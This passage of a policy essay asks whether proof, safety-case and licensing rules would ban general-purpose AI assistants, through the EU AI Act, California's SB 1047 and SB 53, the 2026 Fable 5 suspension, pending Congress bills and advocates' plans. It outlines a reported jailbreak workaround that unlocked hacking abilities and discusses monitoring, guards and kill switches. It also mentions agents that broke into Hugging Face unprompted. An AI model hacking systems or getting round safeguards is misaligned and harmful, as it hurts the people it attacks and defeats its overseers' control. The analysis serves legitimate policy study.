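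Requiring proof would in effect ban general assistants for now, because developers cannot comply and have no clear way to get there. A small share of deployments could be an exception. For example, a company might use an assistant only to draw up delivery schedules and have a conventional program reject any schedule that breaks the rules. It would then not matter how the assistant produced the schedule. Few of the tasks people give an assistant have a checker like this.

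Safety cases leave much more room for judgement. One of the four kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues distinguish relies on control measures, such as filters and monitoring. It is not much use for a bare model, because those measures belong to the system around the model. Another, that the model is *unable* to do serious harm, was easier to make when models were worse at hacking. The developer of a strong model would have to argue mainly that the model can be trusted, and the 2026 incidents make that difficult.

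The developer can add protection to the system around the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend simpler "guards" that do not rely on the AI, such as the program that checks medicines in the discharge summaries. Guards work less well for a general assistant. A guard must understand language to recognise a chemistry question disguised as a tax question, so it will probably be another AI with similar weaknesses. Human reviewers have weaknesses too, because people who supervise an automatic system tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely.

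Safety cases fit deployments best, because each one concerns a particular setting. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues note in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) that researchers working on frontier models have recently departed from this by judging what a model can do wherever people use it. They also warn that safety cases can turn into paperwork, a danger that a review highlighted after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Critics say there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Under the same statute, a lenient regulator might therefore approve an assistant because its safety case was well written, while a strict one could reject every case it received.

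The choice of what to bound also matters for narrow products. The discharge-letter summariser would have a good chance of passing a rule that applied to systems or deployments. But it runs on the same model as the general assistant, so a rule that required a proof about the model would stop both, and the hospital would have to find a model built only for medical letters. Under the most lenient combination, where the rule required only testing and applied only to deployments, companies could keep selling assistants for most everyday purposes, but the regulator would learn little about what the underlying model could do when others used it.

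## What happened when real rules met general-purpose AI?

Legislators and officials have already had to choose between strict and lenient rules for general-purpose AI. The EU drafted its AI Act around declared purposes, then had to accommodate models that have no particular purpose. California considered a bill that excused developers from most of its duties if they could rule out dangerous capabilities. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models for everyone. Each time, critics said that developers could not do what the government wanted. None of these was a complete bounded-operation rule, so they only partly test the objection that such a rule would ban general-purpose AI.

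### The EU AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it borrowed the approach of EU product-safety law. A developer's duties depended mainly on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the developer declared. A system for ranking job applicants counted as high-risk, so its developer would have to assess the risks, document the design and provide for human oversight before selling it. The developer of a spam filter would have almost no duties.

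A large language model has no intended purpose in this sense. One user can ask it to rank job applicants and another to write a limerick. *The Dark Side of ChatGPT* (2023) explains why neither of the likely categories suited such models. Classing them as high-risk because they are general might hold back AI development in the EU. If they were classed as chatbots, which counted as limited-risk, developers would only have to disclose that an AI had generated the answer, which does little to help users notice when it is made up.

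EU governments began working on the problem before ChatGPT came out. *Deconstructing The Ethics of Large Language Models* (2024) recounts that in May 2022 France, which then chaired the member states' negotiations, circulated an amendment on "general-purpose AI systems". By December 2022 the member states had agreed on a position that would have extended many of the high-risk duties to any general-purpose system that someone might use for a high-risk purpose. A developer could have avoided these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in the system's instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse. This exclusion was a kind of task bound, but the developer would only have had to declare it, without showing that the system kept to it.

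The legal scholars Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer objected to this approach in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023). The high-risk duties included a risk-management system covering the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The developer of a tool for ranking job applicants can work through how it might treat them unfairly, but the developer of ChatGPT would have to do the same for hiring, credit scoring, exam marking, policing and every other high-risk use on the EU's list. Hacker, Engel and Mauer thought this would be close to impossible, and so expensive that only the largest companies could attempt it. They wanted the law to focus on specific high-risk applications, with a smaller set of minimum standards for all models.

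Their argument closely resembles the critics' premise about unforeseen tasks, and it was made against a milder requirement. The draft asked developers to assess and manage the risks of many uses. A strict bounded-operation rule would also require them to show that no other uses were possible, and if assessing the risks was infeasible, showing this would be even harder.

A policy brief published in April 2023 took nearly the opposite view. Researchers led by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, wrote it with colleagues from other organisations, and more than 50 people and institutions signed it. They argued that general-purpose models carry risks that nobody can deal with effectively at the application level, because the original developer chooses the training data and design. If the law covered only applications, the developer could profit from a distant use of its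 model while the company that built the application took the blame. They also opposed letting developers shed responsibility with "a standard legal disclaimer", which the good-faith exclusion might have become in practice.

The two sides were mostly answering different questions. Hacker, Engel and Mauer asked whether a developer could foresee every use, and the AI Now group asked who was in a position to reduce the risks. A developer may be unable to list the uses of its model and still be the only party able to fix some of the model's faults. A law can allow for both by giving the developer duties that don't depend on a list of uses.

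The EU more or less did this. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the EU "scrambled" to modify the AI Act for generative models. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act came into force in August 2024 with separate duties for general-purpose *models*. According to *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models* (2024), all developers of such models must meet transparency requirements, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce those risks, and report incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of training computation, the same figure at which ControlAI would require a training licence.

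The Act still requires developers of general-purpose models to declare some bounds. Their technical documentation must state the tasks the model is intended to perform, the acceptable-use policy, and the format of inputs and outputs. But developers do not have to show that the model cannot perform other tasks, and the Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks. Companies that build a high-risk product on such a model must still meet the Act's high-risk requirements for that product.

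Under the Act as adopted, the model duties began to apply in August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Most of the large developers signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, though Meta refused. General assistants remained on sale in Europe, although companies held back some products and features.

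The feasibility objection therefore helped persuade EU lawmakers to redraft the law. No developer had to comply with the version that Hacker, Engel and Mauer criticised, so nobody knows whether a regulator would have read it as strictly as they feared.

Italy briefly lost access to a general assistant, ChatGPT, under privacy law during these negotiations. In 2023, its data protection authority accused OpenAI of collecting users' data unlawfully and failing to keep inappropriate material from children. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country, then restored it after making changes that satisfied the regulator. OpenAI could fix these specific faults without limiting what people used ChatGPT for.

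### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination", the provision that Clymer and colleagues cite. This required the developer to "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping to create a weapon that could cause mass casualties, and carrying out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer also had to leave a safety margin and allow for changes others might make to the model after training.

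Start-up investors and open-source developers were prominent among the bill's opponents. A common complaint was that the bill required developers to prove a negative, since a model that fails every test might still succeed with a better prompt. This was harder because developers were supposed to consider the determination before training, when there was no finished model to test. They also had to answer for strangers' modifications, which is especially difficult if anyone can download the model.

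This was a good criticism of the determination but a weaker one of the bill as a whole. "Reasonably exclude" is a lower standard than proof. More importantly, a developer who could not make the determination could still train the model, but had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write and follow a safety protocol. Making the determination exempted a developer from these duties. The duties themselves raised a milder form of the same problem, because the protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" against the hazardous capabilities, and developers worried about how a court would interpret that phrase after an accident.

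Wiener changed the bill repeatedly over the following months. He renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and then dropped it. He also limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which protected most start-ups and academics. In August 2024, partly in response to Anthropic, he replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and removed the threat of perjury charges for developers who made false statements to the state.

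The change from assurance to "reasonable care" altered what a developer would have to defend. A developer can do everything possible and still fail to provide assurance about its model, whereas reasonable care concerns the developer's own conduct, which courts have long judged in negligence cases. A developer can show that it ran sensible tests and acted on the results even though it cannot show that the model will never help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI continued to oppose it.

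The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The provision behind the "proving a negative" argument had already been removed, so the veto was not a victory for that argument. Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost. He thought that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill imposed strict standards on large models even for basic uses, without considering whether the setting was risky. His objections are closer to Hacker, Engel and Mauer's preference for regulating applications than to a claim that nobody could comply.

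California's next attempt was SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Carnegie Endowment (2025) links the controversy over SB 1047 to a wider shift in state bills from liability toward transparency. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer releasing a new frontier model must also publish its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers must therefore declare something like a task bound, but SB 53 does not require them to demonstrate that the model stays within it. They could probably declare a use as broad as "answering questions and helping with a wide range of work."

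American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that New York and Illinois, like California, have built their laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California implements SB 53 to matter well beyond the state. Developers have kept releasing general-purpose models under these laws. This shows that they can easily comply with a duty to declare intended uses, but it tells us little about whether they could comply with a duty to prove anything about those uses.

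### The suspension of Fable 5

The US case was different because the government acted against a product that people were already using. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected users in June 2026. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has safeguards that restrict its use for hacking, among other things, and Mythos 5 has some of them removed.

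On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones in real time, so it disabled the models for everybody. Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

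The government cited national security, fearing that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards with carefully chosen requests. Anthropic and the administration disagreed sharply about how serious the problem was. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* said that the order gave no specific details and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities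 that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

Anthropic also warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers. It distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which get some forbidden information in specific circumstances, from universal ones, which defeat the safeguards across the board. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic suspected that no company could currently prevent narrow ones. Its strategy was to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to find, then monitor use closely and shut down any that succeeded.

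This is the objection from the previous section, with zero jailbreaks as the standard. But the government did not publish enough for outsiders to tell whether it was really applying that standard. If the workaround opened up all of Mythos 5's hacking abilities, as Fox Business reported, the standard may have been closer to "no jailbreak that removes the main protection", and it is much less clear that this is impossible to meet. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, asking for the legal authority, the technical evaluations and the criteria for restoring access, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

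The department restored access in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, with no change for Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The group had more than 100 members, all US companies or federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, presumably because the government trusted its users. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

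Lutnick attached conditions, writing in a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Bove adds that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release so they could look for weaknesses, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity and a shared response plan. None of these reported commitments required Anthropic to show that Fable 5 could not be jailbroken. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that the politics of the reversal remain unclear, including how much competitive pressure mattered.

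New deployments did not halt either. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks this formalised a practice of government approval for frontier models. A June executive order had set up an officially voluntary pre-release review (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). But Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and notes that in October the administration had still not published the framework or clarified which models it covered. Later releases don't refute Anthropic's prediction, because it was conditional on the government applying the standard to the whole industry, which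 never happened. They do show how much depended on the discretion of officials, who took Fable 5 off the market and then allowed it back within three weeks.

The episode has serious limits as an analogy for a bounded-operation rule. The order restricted who could use the models, not what people could use them for, and it would not have affected American users if Anthropic had been able to identify them. Anthropic had not applied for a licence, and the government did not ask it to declare any tasks, inputs or resources. The order also covered only two models, and Anthropic's others stayed available throughout.

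Two parts of the comparison are more convincing. To show that an assistant respects its exclusions, a developer would rely heavily on safeguards like Fable 5's, so a regulator would have to decide how many jailbreaks it could accept and how serious they could be. A limited restriction can also remove a product completely if the company cannot enforce the limit. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it shut everyone out. Similarly, a company that could not separate lawful programming from hacking might have to withdraw all programming help.

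### The bills before Congress

In its statement, Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Members of Congress have proposed several versions of such a process. In 2025, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to keep advanced systems off the market until they met safety criteria under a testing programme run by the Department of Energy, as Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported. A House bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

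*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills that were the main contenders by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in when the government would step in and how much a developer would have to show.

| Bill | Main sponsor | Power over release | Who tests the models |
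|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developer needs approval before release | Independent verification organisations |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Government can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Models must meet government standards; Commerce Secretary can block release | Government evaluators inside the companies |

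The MONITOR Act is the closest of the three to the licensing rule critics have in mind, because a developer could not release an advanced model without permission. Whether it would amount to a ban depends on what evidence the regulator would accept. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as writing the administration's existing practice into law, and the government has approved general-purpose models under that practice.

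The FRONTIER Act would be the easiest for a general assistant to satisfy, and its coverage does not depend on a model's purpose. The July version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. An earlier draft from the same lawmakers, the Great American AI Act, would have made developers publish intended uses and restrictions much as state laws do, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. It too would have required developers to declare limits without demonstrating them.

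The SAFE AI Act is the strictest overall. Its sponsors call the power to stop dangerous models a "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. This liability would give a company a strong financial reason to keep an agent within its task, but the company would not have to prove in advance that the agent would stay there.

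None of these bills has become law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), voters have given lawmakers a mandate to act on AI, though it is unclear what form the effort will take. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. If the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the emergency power would apply almost immediately.

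Hashim and colleagues mention no requirement in any of the three bills for developers to declare a model's tasks and show that it keeps to them. The closest wording is in the SAFE AI Act, which would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies "specify ... and adhere to bounds". But these bounds would limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing a model, which could include computing power, whereas task, input and resource bounds limit how a system operates. A company could agree to make its next model only slightly more capable than the last, keep that promise, and still sell the model as a general assistant.

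## Do advocates intend to stop general-purpose AI?

Some advocates, when accused of seeking a hidden ban, say that a ban is their aim, but advocates' published plans are more varied. An advocate might want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, stop companies from training more general-purpose models, or take today's assistants off the market. These aims are easy to confuse, but someone who fears superintelligence may not object to ChatGPT as it is.

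Texts by Anthony Aguirre, ControlAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Stuart Russell cover most of the range of advocates' positions. All four advocates want to prevent superintelligence, at least until somebody knows how to control it, but they disagree about how much else has to stop.

### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, though he wrote his plan in his own name. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of three properties, each at or above the level of very capable people:

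- autonomy: the system can carry out tasks of many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight;
- generality: it handles a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones;
- intelligence: it matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general system, does so across a broad range.

Many existing systems have one of these. A self-driving car has autonomy, AlphaFold has intelligence, and GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, has generality. Aguirre thinks the worst risks come from systems with all three, because only those could replace people wholesale or escape their control. He wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead, which may be very powerful but does not combine all three.

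In the policy chapter of *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre says the main thing governments should prohibit is a runaway to superintelligence, while they should manage general, powerful AI, "which we already have". He therefore does not aim to withdraw today's assistants. He also mentions a prohibition on full AGI in that chapter, but his detailed rules would allow it if the developer could produce very strong evidence of safety.

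The plan has four parts. Companies would first have to measure and report the computation behind any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Governments would then cap computation at 10^27 FLOP for training a system and 10^20 FLOP/s (roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips) for running it. The training count includes any larger model that supplied training data, so a company could not evade the cap by training a small model on a huge model's output. Aguirre admits that computation is an imperfect proxy for danger, but regulators can measure it. The chips could also help enforce the cap. A regulator could license a chip for a set amount of computation, after which the chip would stop until it received new permission. This is a resource bound in the full sense because the hardware would enforce it.

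The third part is liability. Under ordinary fault-based rules, someone harmed by an AI system has to show that a company was careless. For systems strong in all three properties, Aguirre wants strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were careful. The law often holds keepers of wild animals to the same standard. Liability would also be joint and several, so everyone responsible for the product would be liable and would have to settle their shares among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

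A developer could return to fault-based liability through any of five "safe harbours". It could show that its system is weak (below expert level at its intended tasks), narrow (built for a fixed and limited set of tasks) or passive (barely able to act without direct human control, even after modest modification). It could guarantee that the system is safe and controllable. Or it could keep the system's computation under a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. The last option requires only a credible estimate of the computation. For the others, an agency or an accredited auditor must approve a safety case.

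This considerably weakens the critics' objection as it applies to Aguirre. The narrow harbour depends on limiting a system's tasks, but a developer can choose another harbour. Aguirre's example is a "capable and trustworthy but limited personal assistant". It would be general and autonomous but not very intelligent by his measure, and nobody would have to list its tasks.

The fourth part is a set of licensing tiers, with more evidence required at each step.

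| Tier | Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | None of the three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | One | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| RT-2 | Two | Registration | Safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below an authorised level; independent audits |
| RT-3 | All three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees the same, plus a kill switch nobody can remove, alignment with human values and robustness to malicious use |
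| RT-4 | All three, and above either compute cap | Ban until countries agree to lift the cap | Ban until countries agree to lift the cap |

### Which tier would a current assistant fall in?

Among his examples of older systems, Aguirre counts GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor expert-level, which puts it in RT-1. He counts OpenAI's o3 as both general and intelligent, which puts it in RT-2. These labels can be crude. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and video games, also counts as both general and intelligent, so a regulator who applied the labels literally would require a safety case and independent audits for it.

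The strongest assistants on sale in late 2026 probably belong in RT-3 or above. They are clearly general, and they do expert-level work in many fields, though they still make odd mistakes on easy questions. They also work through long tasks with tools, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without anyone directing them. A developer could remove the tools from its product, but the system might still count as autonomous, because Aguirre's definition includes systems that people can *easily make* act alone.

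Whether any of them reaches RT-4 depends on training computation. In March 2025, Aguirre believed that no existing system had used 10^27 FLOP. Companies publish few figures for their newest models, and his method counts computation that they usually leave out, such as that used to generate training data with another model. Some current assistants may be over the cap.

An RT-3 assistant would face roughly the standard that developers already find hardest to meet. Aguirre's wording allows some risk, since the safety case only has to keep it below an authorised level. But "robustness to malicious use" could mean anything from resisting most attacks to having no jailbreaks at all, and Anthropic doubted that any company could achieve the latter. A developer also cannot get a training plan approved after it has trained the model. Unless the law made an exception for existing models, the best current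 assistants would have to be withdrawn, and customers would fall back on something like o3, which is much weaker but still a general assistant.

Aguirre meant his limits to stop systems that the industry had not yet built. If a legislature enacted his tiers unchanged today, some products already on sale would exceed those limits. Fixed limits tend to become outdated in this way. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked Congress for a means of immediately pausing development of AI more powerful than GPT-4. A pause at that level, if nobody had updated it, would have ruled out most of the assistants people use now. Aguirre does say that governments should adjust his caps, but that includes lowering them as algorithms improve as well as raising them once AI is provably safe.

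### ControlAI's twenty years

The later phases of *A Narrow Path* describe how ControlAI would use the 20 years without superintelligence that it proposes. Phase 1 would build international institutions so that the restrictions survive rivalry between countries. Phase 2 would develop a science of measuring intelligence and methods for engineering AI that is safe by design, which would provide the foundations for very powerful AI under human control.

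ControlAI does not oppose powerful AI permanently, nor does it want to end the training of large models. It proposes licensing training runs above 10^25 FLOP, which would make little sense if nobody could get a licence. But it also proposes prohibiting systems of any size that lack a safety case. Depending on how a regulator judged those cases, a plan meant to prevent superintelligence could also remove ordinary assistants.

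Aguirre endorses ControlAI's plan as an alternative to his own. He describes it as more centralised, with one international body handling all frontier development and with flat prohibitions instead of graduated restrictions. He thinks it would need even more political will.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley that has studied the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, goes further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as the danger lasts, potentially for decades. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but its working rules depend on computation.

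| Type of training | Computation | Rule |
|---|---:|---|
| New model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Any permitted training | Above 10^22 FLOP | Allow if American and Chinese inspectors on site approve, using only listed techniques |
| Any training | Below 10^22 FLOP | Allow without approval |

The ban on new models starts at a tenth of the training compute at which ControlAI would require a licence, and a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. One of them was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that took about four times that to train.

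They set the limit low because algorithms keep improving. They use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a developer could match a 10^24 FLOP model with only 10^22 FLOP, the level below which nobody checks. The treaty would therefore also ban or monitor research that makes general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips. A reader of ControlAI's plan had objected that monitoring data centres does not easily stop algorithmic progress.

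The treaty makes two kinds of exception, one of which is for narrow AI. It permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, provided the research does not advance general abilities. Its technical body could also authorise training runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

The other exception covers AI that already exists. Scher and colleagues accept that there are legitimate reasons to keep running current versions of ChatGPT, and the treaty would let data centres do so under supervision. These models would stay on sale, but companies could retrain them only lightly, so they would slowly go out of date. New general-purpose models would also remain lawful if they were small enough. Even MIRI's treaty would therefore freeze general-purpose AI at about its 2025 level rather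 than ban it completely.

The exception for existing assistants relies on a judgement from August 2025 that running the models of the time did not obviously help anyone build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warn that if companies train a model that is dangerous merely to run, governments will have to control its use as well as its training. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a treaty signed now might restrict today's assistants more than the draft would have restricted those of 2025.

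Scher and colleagues kept the thresholds of 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP in the version they presented at a conference in 2026. They also linked the treaty to a statement from late 2025, in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Someone could sign that statement without wanting to stop every new model above 10^24 FLOP.

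### Russell's burden of proof

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that providers of nuclear power, aircraft, medicines and sandwiches must show that their products meet safety criteria before selling them. He said AI companies should have to do the same, and added, "If that's not possible, so be it."

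Russell (2023) was just as blunt in the spoken version, *AI Regulation*. He expected developers to plead that language models have no notion of truth and are only trying to help, and he said "This is no excuse" in reply.

*Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December, proposes "red lines", or behaviours that a developer must prove its system will never show. Examples include copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information and defaming real people. Russell does not ask developers to list an assistant's tasks. A regulator would immediately shut down any system that crossed a red line. For open-source models, this would apply to every copy, so each copy would have to register itself and contain code that lets the regulator switch it off.

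Of the four, Russell comes closest to accepting the loss of today's assistants. One false accusation against a real person crosses a red line, and Russell told the Senate that training had made bad answers rarer but had not eliminated them. He reportedly doubts that any large language model could show that it complies with even four such rules. He said, when the subject came up at a press briefing on a proposal for global red lines, that companies can comply by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe.

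Even so, withdrawal is not Russell's goal, though he would accept it. He predicts in his testimony that researchers will eventually develop provably safe AI, which governments can then make compulsory. He also sketches a way to enforce this, using computers that run a program only if it comes with a proof of its own safety.

The comparison with aircraft and medicines is weaker than it looks, because regulators in those fields do not ask for proof that nothing will go wrong. Aircraft designers work to a very low failure rate, and doctors prescribe many drugs with known side effects. An AI regulator could approve a general assistant if it tolerated a low rate of defamation, but not if it took the word "proofs" in Russell's December statement literally. The World Economic Forum (2025) notes concerns about whether compliance with behavioural red lines is technically feasible. It also mentions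 a safety case as one possible certification requirement. A safety case would be easier to provide than a proof.

Put side by side, the plans differ most in how they would treat further general-purpose models.

| Plan | Superintelligence | Further general-purpose models | Today's assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Ban until countries agree to lift the caps | Allow, with more evidence at each tier | Keep in principle; the strongest might not qualify |
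| ControlAI | Prevent for at least 20 years | Allow with a safety case, and a licence if large | Keep if each has a safety case |
| MIRI | Ban, perhaps for decades | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, with exceptions for specific uses | Keep, with little retraining |
| Russell | Wait until it is provably safe | Allow if the developer can show compliance | Withdraw any that cross a red line |

### Do the rules reach further than the aims?

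Critics can accept the aim of preventing superintelligence and still object that these rules would stop much else. Large AI companies have long asked for regulation in proportion to risk. Fortune (2023) quotes a Google document that says AI is too important not to regulate, but that rules should be "proportionately tailored to mitigate risks" and still allow innovation. Google wrote this before Aguirre, ControlAI or MIRI published their plans, but proportionality is a reasonable test to apply to them. An assistant that drafts appointment letters is not a step towards superintelligence, yet under ControlAI's brief its developer would need a safety case.

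Advocates reply that nobody can define more precisely which systems to prohibit. Russell concedes that no one knows how to write a rule that prohibits only the systems that threaten humanity's existence. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting computation, with a wide margin for error.

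This is a good argument for some margin, but it does not settle how wide the margin should be or who should bear the burden. MIRI's margin is very wide, and the institute openly lists the loss of beneficial AI among the drawbacks. But its treaty puts most of that burden on future products, and a company can use a numerical threshold to tell whether the ban applies to it. With a required safety case, the burden depends on what the regulator will accept, and a company may not find that out until it has built the product.

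Aguirre says that companies claim to favour reasonable regulation but nearly always oppose any particular example, such as California's SB 1047. This is partly fair, although Anthropic cautiously supported the bill after it was amended. He also says that good rules change the direction of innovation, not the amount. That is doubtful for his own plan, because a cap that stops the largest training runs would surely reduce one kind of innovation, as he intends.

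Some people in the industry may privately want a limit that applies to everyone. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), Russell describes a conversation with the head of one of the largest AI companies, who was frightened of what AI might do but could not slow down because competitors would overtake the company.

People who distrust government power have a different complaint, that officials could abuse the powers MIRI's proposed treaty would give them. Officials would track AI chips, interview researchers and place auditors inside some organisations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but they argue that the present course is worse because it could leave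 superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. That reply will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is near, since those who doubt it will see no benefit to match the new government powers.

### Would an open ban be more honest?

Critics say that if advocates know nobody can meet a condition, they should call it a ban and defend it as one. The forum comment *Can you say more about what part of this relates to a ban on AI development?* argues that a burden-of-proof rule, enforced as written, would be "a full ban on AI development", since nobody can currently prove an AI system safe. A looser version might require a six-thousand-page "proof" that satisfies an official. Only companies with compliance departments could then develop AI, and the paperwork might have little to do with safety. Free-market critics of licensing often make a similar objection, that it protects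 large companies from small ones.

Russell can fairly reply that he hid nothing when he said "so be it." His better argument is about incentives. He expects red lines to push developers to research how to make AI predictable and controllable, as the Clean Air Act pushed carmakers to develop catalytic converters. A flat ban gives a company no reason to do that research, because no result would get its product approved. But carmakers could measure how far they were from meeting the standard, and nobody can say how far a language model is from a proof that it will never defame anyone. Russell's rule would therefore push developers to do this research only if the regulator accepted something short of proof.

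An explicit ban can also be narrower than a condition that developers must meet. MIRI calls its treaty a halt and specifies exactly where it begins. ControlAI's UK bill targets superintelligence, without the safety-case requirement that might have covered ordinary assistants. But somebody then has to decide which systems are getting too close to superintelligence, and the bill gives much of that work to ministers. A condition on developers spares the government this task, but more harmless products may fail to meet it.

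### The dispute over "found systems"

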